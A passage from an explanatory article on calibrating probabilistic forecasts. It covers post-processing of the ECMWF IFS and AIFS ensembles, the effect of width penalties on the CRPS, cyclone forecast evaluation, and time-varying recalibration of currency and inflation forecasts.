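One likely reason for the overconfidence is that a model's value for a grid cell smooths out local gusts and terrain, which affect a station's ten-minute average. Kocsis and Baran suggest that grid spacing, 9 kilometres for IFS and about 30 for AIFS, partly explains the difference between the models. Lang and colleagues had earlier compared the two at a different set of stations for February to September 2024, and found that AIFS did better in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the period and the stations.

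Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles using the previous 60 days. One method states a normal density truncated at zero, with parameters

μ = a + b² · (ensemble mean) and σ² = c² + d² · (ensemble variance).

It fits a, b, c and d separately for each station by minimising the CRPS. σ stays nearly constant within a training window if d is close to 0, and varies more with the ensemble's spread as d increases. The other method predicts 50 quantiles with curves fitted to groups of similar stations.

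Both corrections made the rank histograms much flatter, though some overconfidence remained. They also removed most of the difference between the ensembles. With the truncated normal density, IFS was significantly better up to day 4, while AIFS was slightly but not significantly better from day 5 to day 12. The quantile method had flatter histograms and better coverage, but the truncated normal had better CRPS during the first week, possibly because it adapted to each station separately.

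Corrected forecasts are usually wider than raw ones, especially a few days ahead. To limit this, Baran and Mihalina (2026, *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*) trained networks to minimise the CRPS plus α times the width of the stated interval. They trained on ECMWF temperature forecasts for 122 European stations from 2017 and tested on those from 2018. The width penalty narrowed the intervals by 8.2 to 12.5 per cent without worsening the mean CRPS.

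The combined loss is improper because its expected value is lowest for a density narrower than the true one. With α = 0.01 and a 96 per cent interval, the best normal density has a standard deviation 13 per cent too small. Its intervals contain only 93 per cent of outcomes, yet its expected CRPS is 0.5 per cent worse. An unchanged CRPS is therefore weak evidence that narrower intervals still have the right coverage. Baran and Mihalina also report that coverage hardly fell, which is better evidence. They designed the penalty to push the network towards a more accurate mean, which may partly explain the narrower intervals.

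### Forecasts of tropical cyclones

Cyclones cover a tiny part of the globe, so a global average score contains little information about them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) therefore computes the CRPS both globally and in regions around observed cyclone tracks. Near cyclones, GenCast had a lower CRPS than FCN3, another AI model, even though only FCN3 was trained on a CRPS-based objective. But GenCast also had the larger bias in peak wind speed. These results can coexist because the CRPS averages over every grid point in the region, and the strongest wind occurs at only a few.

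Regions drawn around observed tracks include storms that formed, but may leave out places where a model wrongly predicted one. This selection by outcome can favour models that exaggerate the chance of a storm. Adding regions around all the models' predicted tracks would also count false alarms.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced in August that the company's cyclone model can give an extra day of warning. In September, Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reported that the model's track forecasts for the 2026 season had so far been more accurate than those of any other publicly available model or the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Average track error measures how far the central forecast was from the storm, so a model could have the smallest average error and still give too narrow a range of possible tracks.

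### When the noise shifts over time

An unchanged forecaster can lose its calibration when noisy cases become more or less common. The table shows the coverage of 90 per cent intervals in the running example as the share of noisy inputs moves away from one half.

| Forecaster | 20% noisy | 50% noisy | 80% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 96% | 90% | 84% |
| C | 94% | 90% | 86% |

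B is auto-calibrated only when the share is one half. A stays calibrated at any share because it is right at every input, but this depends on a stable relationship between the inputs and the noise. If every true standard deviation doubled, A's 90 per cent intervals would contain only 59 per cent of outcomes.

Re-estimating the spread from recent errors helps, but with a delay. If a forecaster uses the last 60 daily errors and the true standard deviation jumps from 1 to 2, coverage of the 90 per cent intervals falls to about 59 per cent at first and recovers to only about 81 per cent after 30 days. A shorter window adapts faster but gives noisier estimates. Kocsis and Baran tried a 30-day window and found the models unstable for forecasts beyond ten days.

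*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) studies this problem for forecasts that average the densities of several models. In one simulation, the combined densities alternate between periods when they are too wide and periods when they are too narrow. The pooled PIT histogram is almost flat, so a single recalibration map estimated from all past cases changes the densities very little. A map that updates after every outcome improves the mean log score by 0.07 to 0.09 per period.

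However, the single map did better than the updating map in simulations where the miscalibration was constant, because it used all the past data while the updating map kept adjusting to random variation. Updating also made successive PIT values depend on each other in some simulations, so it can flatten the histogram but reduce independence.

### Exchange rates and inflation

Wu and Griffin also applied their methods to monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar from June 1990 to July 2020. Exchange rates have calm periods and volatile ones, such as the 2008–09 financial crisis. One forecast averaged the densities of 32 models, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found that its PIT values did not depart significantly from uniformity for any currency, so recalibration had little to correct. No version of recalibration improved the log score significantly, and one fixed map worsened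 it by about 0.04 per month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar.

For a second forecast, Wu and Griffin combined the models by Bayesian predictive synthesis, McAlinn and West's 2019 method, which estimates the models' biases over time. Its 90 per cent intervals were wider than those of the averaged densities for every currency and contained up to 96 per cent of outcomes. For the pound, they narrowed slowly over the years and barely changed during the crisis, while those of the averaged densities widened sharply and then narrowed. The two forecasts had similar average log scores despite this difference in how they handled changing noise.

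Recalibration helped the second forecast more. Recalibration maps that were updated over time significantly improved its log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 per month. Its intervals had been widest early in the period, so a map that could correct them more strongly at first may have had an advantage. Wu and Griffin did not test this explanation formally.

The inflation record covers quarterly US data from 1961 to 2014. The average of four models' densities tended to overpredict inflation and failed three tests of uniformity. It passed those tests after recalibration by each of the six methods, but successive PIT values were still dependent, so the forecasts were still missing some pattern in the series.

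The scores improved much less than the histograms. A fixed map with two parameters improved the mean log score by 0.032 and a fixed map with 13 parameters worsened it by 0.045, but neither change was significant. The more flexible map probably fitted chance patterns, because it was estimated from at most 150 past PIT values. Updating two-parameter maps improved the 90 per cent interval score by about 5 per cent.

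### Dependent cases and changing systems

Records of forecasts often contain less information than their size suggests. Kocsis and Baran's comparison has about 730,000 forecasts for each number of days ahead, but one storm can affect hundreds of stations at once. They therefore averaged the scores over all stations, which left 79 daily averages, and resampled blocks of consecutive days to estimate the uncertainty. If the correlation between neighbouring days were 0.5 and halved with each further day, the 79 averages would contain only about as much information as 26 independent days. The record also covers only one autumn in the northern hemisphere, so it can't show how the ensembles perform across the seasons.

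As with benchmarks, the true densities are unknown, so the best possible score is also unknown. At Stateline, the autoregressive method's own outcomes could not have shown that a CRPS of 0.97 was possible. Another method reached that score by using data from nearby towers, which helped predict part of the variation that the autoregressive method had treated as noise. A still better method may exist.

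The forecasting systems also change. ECMWF upgraded both IFS and AIFS on 12 May 2026, so the comparison from autumn 2025 describes versions that are no longer in use. A correction fitted to the old ensembles may also be wrong for the new ones until there are enough new outcomes to refit it.
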